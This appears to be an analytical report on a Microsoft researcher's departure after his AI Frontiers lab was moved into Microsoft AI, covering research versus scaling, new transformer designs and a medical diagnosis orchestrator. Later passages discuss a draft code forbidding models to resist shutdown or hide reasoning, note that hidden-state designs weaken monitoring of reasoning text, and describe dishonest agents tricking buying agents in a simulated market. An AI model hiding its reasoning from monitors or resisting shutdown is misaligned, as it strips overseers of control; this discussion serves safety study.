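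The conclusion depends on how likely each experiment is to succeed. If the chance were one in a hundred, the average would fall to just under 99 units, and the manager would be right to skip the research. Langford doesn't estimate how often such research succeeds. He offers one promising case: experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, suggest that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might match a model twice its size. With half the parameters and the same amount of data, training and using the model would take roughly half the arithmetic, provided that the recursion added little. With the AI industry's investments approaching a trillion dollars, he asks what halving those costs would be worth. It would be worth a great deal, but one success picked out afterwards is little evidence of how many other ideas failed.

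Microsoft AI could also answer that it doesn't need to make such discoveries itself. It already borrows published designs from Google and Nvidia, and ByteDance's experiments are public too. But a company that waits for others to publish gets each idea no sooner than its rivals do, and never gets the ideas they keep secret. It also needs people who can recognise a good idea and make it work in a large model, which is roughly what Langford's group was offering to do.

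Langford objects to scaling as the only method. He regards innovation and size as competing ideals that a lab has to balance, and thinks it short-sighted to adopt one completely and drop the other. In a lab devoted only to scaling, he writes, the main work is finding, making and refining data, which was far from what his group did. He adds that he finds such a lab "not fun", which is a good reason for him to leave but not a reason for Microsoft to change course.

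The most serious charge against Microsoft AI is that it ignored the research it had just taken over. Langford writes that while he was there he could not get innovations into use "or even seriously considered". He doesn't name the proposals or the people who turned them down. At most nine weeks passed between the transfer and his post, so he also had little time. Microsoft AI was training MAI-Base-2 in August and September, so it had settled that model's design before AI Frontiers arrived and could hardly have used the new ideas before its next model. This may explain why nothing reached a product, but it does not explain a refusal to consider the ideas, since considering them would have taken a few meetings and some small experiments.

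### Who left and who stayed

Langford found places for the members of his group as best he could, then left. He writes that every other founding member of the lab's leadership "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". He gives no names or dates, and it is not entirely clear from his wording whether they had all left or had only decided that other employers valued research more. So Langford's departure is the only one confirmed by a first-hand public statement.

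Kamar was running AI Frontiers by 2024, and in mid-November 2026 EconoTimes reported that the lab's page listed her as corporate vice president and lab director. If she was part of the founding leadership, either the page was out of date or Langford did not mean that everyone in that group had already left. The listing is still the best available evidence of her role, and it suggests that the lab kept the same director after the move.

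Neither Microsoft nor Microsoft AI appears to have replied publicly to Langford, whose charges about Microsoft AI remain uncorroborated. EconoTimes compared his post with the lab's announcement from more than seven weeks earlier, but quoted no response from the company.

### Why Langford did not return to Microsoft Research

Langford considered returning to Microsoft Research and talked to people there, but decided against it for two reasons. He is not comfortable in a company where his research has "no path to real use", and he thought that if he could not get his ideas adopted from inside Microsoft AI, he had even less chance from outside. Because one division builds Microsoft's large models, a researcher elsewhere in the company who has a better way to train them has to persuade that division to adopt it.

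He also fears a breakdown of what he calls the "basic deal" at Microsoft Research: "do good work and good things happen." In his view, AI Frontiers had done good work, but it lost its place in the organisation anyway. He would not be surprised to see this happen to others until Microsoft Research's leaders develop the will to organise effectively. Much the same criticism led him to start AI Frontiers, so he blames the laboratory for being too loosely organised as well as Microsoft AI for being too narrow.

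Burger's "contract" was a different promise. He told Analyse Asia that nobody would dictate a researcher's subject, and the lab says the transfer did not change its subjects. But he was speaking only for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft could end the promise's coverage of researchers by moving their whole lab out of that division. Those who stayed have some reason to wonder how much it protects them.

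Since AI Frontiers left, the heads of Microsoft Research do not seem to have said publicly what the labs are for. The nearest statements came earlier. In March, GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy had called for both research and practical results. *Doug Burger*, a Microsoft Research profile that was online in early September, describes him as leading more than 700 researchers and engineers, with the task of producing "strategic breakthroughs in artificial intelligence and computer science". AI was therefore still part of the laboratory's stated purpose just before the transfer, but neither Tsyganskiy nor Burger has explained how its researchers should now get their ideas into Microsoft's largest models.

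## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

Langford's case for research depends largely on published designs, so outsiders can check much of it. His main example is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which he and seven co-authors described in August 2026.

### Does research on new designs pay as well as scaling?

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes each token up through a stack of layers. The top layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which the model chooses its next token. The model then discards the list and starts again at the bottom with only the chosen token. Wang, Cai and colleagues point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) that this token carries very little of the information in the hidden state. Their model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so each choice carries at most 17 bits of information, while the hidden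 state contains 1,536 numbers. Later steps can look up earlier results, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced, so the lower layers can't work further on a conclusion reached near the top unless the model writes it out as text.

The new design feeds the hidden state back in along with the token:

input = (W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e)

Here h is the hidden state from the previous step, e is the list of numbers that represents the chosen token, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The token acts like a set of volume controls on the hidden state. This adds less than 1% to the arithmetic for each token, and it slowed generation by 2.3% in a test on one H100 chip.

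Training is harder with feedback because each position needs the result from the one before, whereas an ordinary transformer learns from every position in a text at once. Wang and colleagues address this by running the model over the whole text several times, with each new pass taking in the hidden states from the last one, shifted one position along. Three passes were enough for the states to settle. Every pass takes about as much compute as ordinary training, so the team added the extra passes only in the last quarter of its longer runs.

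These are percentage scores for the one-billion-parameter models after further training to follow instructions:

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full Bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

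On all four tests, the new design beat a standard model trained on the same amount of text, and on three of them it beat one trained on two and a half times as much. These scores come from the training schedule that used the most compute, and the model also processed each prompt twice. Wang and colleagues estimate more cautiously that, overall, their models match or approach standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens.

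That looks like a saving of a third, since a model that needs N tokens instead of 1.5N does without 0.5N of them. But the extra passes use computing power too. If a run averages c passes per token, the saving in computation is

1 − c/1.5

On the schedule with fewer passes, 75% of training used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, so c is 1.28 and the saving in computing power is about 15%. On the schedule with more passes, a quarter of training used three, so c is 1.5 and the saving disappears. That schedule also produced better models, so 1.5 may be too low for it. Still, the design saves text more reliably than computing power. It would be most useful to a lab that is running out of good data or wants a better model at almost the same running cost.

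Langford bases his hope of halving costs on ByteDance's Recycler, the variant he says might match a model twice its size. That would be a bigger gain than the one Wang and colleagues estimate, and the claim is based on his description.

In another paper from his group, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network alongside the transformer to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They proved that if the predictions were perfect, each hidden state would contain everything in the text so far that matters for what follows. The small network can also draft several tokens for the transformer to check together, which made generation up to 3.3 times faster. Labs already use other drafting methods, so the gain over current practice is probably smaller.

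*Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up Muon, a training method that evens out each update to a matrix of parameters so that no direction dominates. This step takes a lot of computation, so Dion3 applies it to only a fraction of the rows at a time, such as a quarter. The other rows keep accumulating changes until their turn comes. Together with faster software, this made the step up to six times faster, and the resulting models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, predicted text slightly better. But the step takes only 1% to 17% of training time, so the whole run would be 1% to 14% shorter.

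### Do small experiments carry over to frontier size?

MAI-Base-2 has 80 times as many active parameters as the largest Full Bandwidth model. Wang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more, because the top layer of a deeper stack should hold richer information. Their schedule that used less compute was stable at 200 billion tokens, but at 400 billion the model became unstable when feedback continued for more passes than it had trained with. Using four passes instead of three in the last stage fixed the problem. The instability is still a reason for caution, because a frontier run would be many times longer.

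Reinforcement learning, the stage that taught MAI-Thinking-1 to reason, is another obstacle. Developers often need to calculate how likely the current model would be to give an answer that an earlier version wrote. An ordinary transformer can do this for all the tokens at once. The new design needs hidden states that it doesn't have, and it can only calculate them exactly by going through the answer token by token. A few parallel passes give a good approximation. In a test on four answers, three passes led to the same next token as the exact calculation 99.88% of the time. The team had not yet tried this in reinforcement learning.

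Muon is an encouraging precedent. Amsel and colleagues say it is becoming the usual choice for frontier models, and Moonshot, a Chinese lab, has used it to train a trillion-parameter model. They attribute Moonshot's success partly to the model's shape and the way the lab divided work among its chips, which happened to suit the method. New methods can carry over to large models, but often only after a good deal of engineering, which is an argument for having researchers and large-scale engineers in the same organisation.

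Several other groups have published designs similar to the Full Bandwidth Transformer. Wang and colleagues could not tell which would work best at large scale because they did "not have the resources for verification". This supports Langford's complaint that the lab was short of computing power.

### Does Microsoft AI neglect research?

Langford's phrase "aggressively not research" is too strong if it means that Microsoft AI does no research. The division reports that MAI-Base-2 is at least six times as compute-efficient as its predecessor, which suggests that better methods contributed, since adding chips could not have produced that gain by itself. The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes experiments that failed, and Microsoft AI has hired Farhadi and other academics.

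The phrase fits better if research means changing the basic design. Much of Microsoft AI's published work refines existing designs, with better data, faster software and more even use of experts. Its ladder of small models suits this kind of refinement.

Microsoft AI could use the same ladder to test Langford's ideas at several model sizes, for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier run. Wang and colleagues have published their code, and they can add feedback late in the training of an ordinary model. Langford's charge is fair if Microsoft AI refused even to try the design, as he suggests, but the company had a good reason to say no if it ran the test and the gain shrank at larger sizes.

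It is also unclear who will produce the next such ideas. Wang and Cai did their work as interns at AI Frontiers, and Langford says the lab will take no interns in the coming year. But the transfer does not explain every departure. Kwangjun Ahn, a co-author of both the Next Latent and Dion3 papers, had moved from Microsoft Research to Nvidia by August 2026, before the transfer.

### Can work from Microsoft Research reach products?

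Phi and AutoGen both had the "path to real use" that Langford thought his own work would lack at Microsoft Research. Microsoft builds a version of Phi, Phi Silica, into Windows on its Copilot+ PCs, where it can summarise and rewrite text without sending it to a data centre. In October 2025 Microsoft combined AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, an existing toolkit for developers, to make the Microsoft Agent Framework.

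Neither case contradicts Langford's point about his own work. A small model can run as one feature of Windows, and developers can adopt a toolkit without anyone retraining a frontier model. But a new transformer design depends on Microsoft AI, so research like Langford's has the fewest ways to reach products.

The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a program for difficult medical cases, appears to be Microsoft AI's own work rather than a joint project with Microsoft Research. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) lists all 15 of its authors under Microsoft AI, and Fortune (2025) gives Harsha Nori's post as head of AI at Microsoft AI Health. The connection with Microsoft Research is through individuals such as Eric Horvitz, one of the paper's authors, who is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a former head of Microsoft Research's labs. Horvitz has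 worked on computer diagnosis since the 1980s and had already written with Nori about GPT-4 in medicine. The paper's acknowledgements also credit work "across many teams at Microsoft".

The team turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step test. A doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. One language model holds the case file and reveals only the information requested. Another judges the diagnosis. The orchestrator makes a single language model play five doctors, each with one job: ranking the most likely diseases, choosing tests, looking for contrary evidence, objecting to unnecessary expense or checking for errors.

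| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from OpenAI's model. The orchestrator mainly cut the cost, by 70%, while keeping accuracy about the same. It helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. King and Nori (2025) wrote in their announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the program was right in up to 85% of cases and more cost-effective than physicians. Those two results come from different settings, and the one that reached 85% cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians did.

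The comparison with doctors is also less favourable to the program than it looks. The physicians were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Their average score was about 20%, which Suleyman had presented as the highest; the best of them scored 41%. None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the program diagnoses disease in healthy people. They did not claim to have shown that it works in ordinary care.

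Microsoft AI's program got its result by organising an existing model's work, much as AI Frontiers had done with Magentic-One, and Microsoft AI published the method. This is more relevant to the dispute at Microsoft because it indicates that Microsoft AI was willing to do this sort of research in 2025, at least in medicine.

### Who does the safety research?

AI Frontiers studied problems that arise when agents deal with one another, which tests of a single agent can miss. For Magentic Marketplace, a Microsoft Research project, the lab simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. Its November 2025 paper reports that agents built on leading models could find good deals when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly helped sellers 10 to 30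 times as much as offering better quality. Dishonest sellers could trick some of the agents into paying them. An agent that works reliably alone could still cost its user money in such a market.

Microsoft AI's most visible safety work concerns how its own models should behave. On 14 September 2026, the day AI Frontiers announced its move, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for MAI models with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft forbids the models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence.

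Suleyman described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, in an interview carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Daws, 2026) reports that it covers both training and deployment. A written rule changes a model only when developers turn it into training examples, rewards and tests. Microsoft AI intends the code to guide development from 2027, so the models it released in November 2026 can't show whether the rules work.

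The rule about reasoning also bears on Langford's research. Developers can look for bad intentions in the text that a model writes while it reasons. The Full Bandwidth Transformer does more of its work in hidden states, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes such monitoring harder. They suggest building tools that read the hidden states directly. Developers would find it harder to tell whether such a model was hiding anything, so Microsoft AI has a safety reason to be wary of the design, whether or not that reason influenced its response to Langford.

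Suleyman also told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the top labs to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

Microsoft AI and the wider company seem to share responsibility for the safety of MAI models, with Microsoft setting the rules and Microsoft AI, as the developer, having to meet them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a company-wide standard for all the models Microsoft develops, and says the company has strengthened its reviews before release. The report's online summary, which uses MAI image models as a case study, adds that the standard now separates the duties of a model's developers from those of its deployers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers dangers to national security and large-scale dangers to public safety. It requires the company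 to work out how a dangerous capability could cause harm and to base its tests on that.

The fate of the safety work at AI Frontiers is less clear. In its notice about the move, Microsoft Research credits the lab with safety research and red teaming (deliberately attacking agents to find their weaknesses). The lab still studies the reliability of agents, but the notice does not assign the safety research to any team. The move could make that research more useful, because people who know how agents fail now work in the division that trains the models. It also puts them under the same management as the people whose models they would be testing, which makes Microsoft's company-wide reviews more important.
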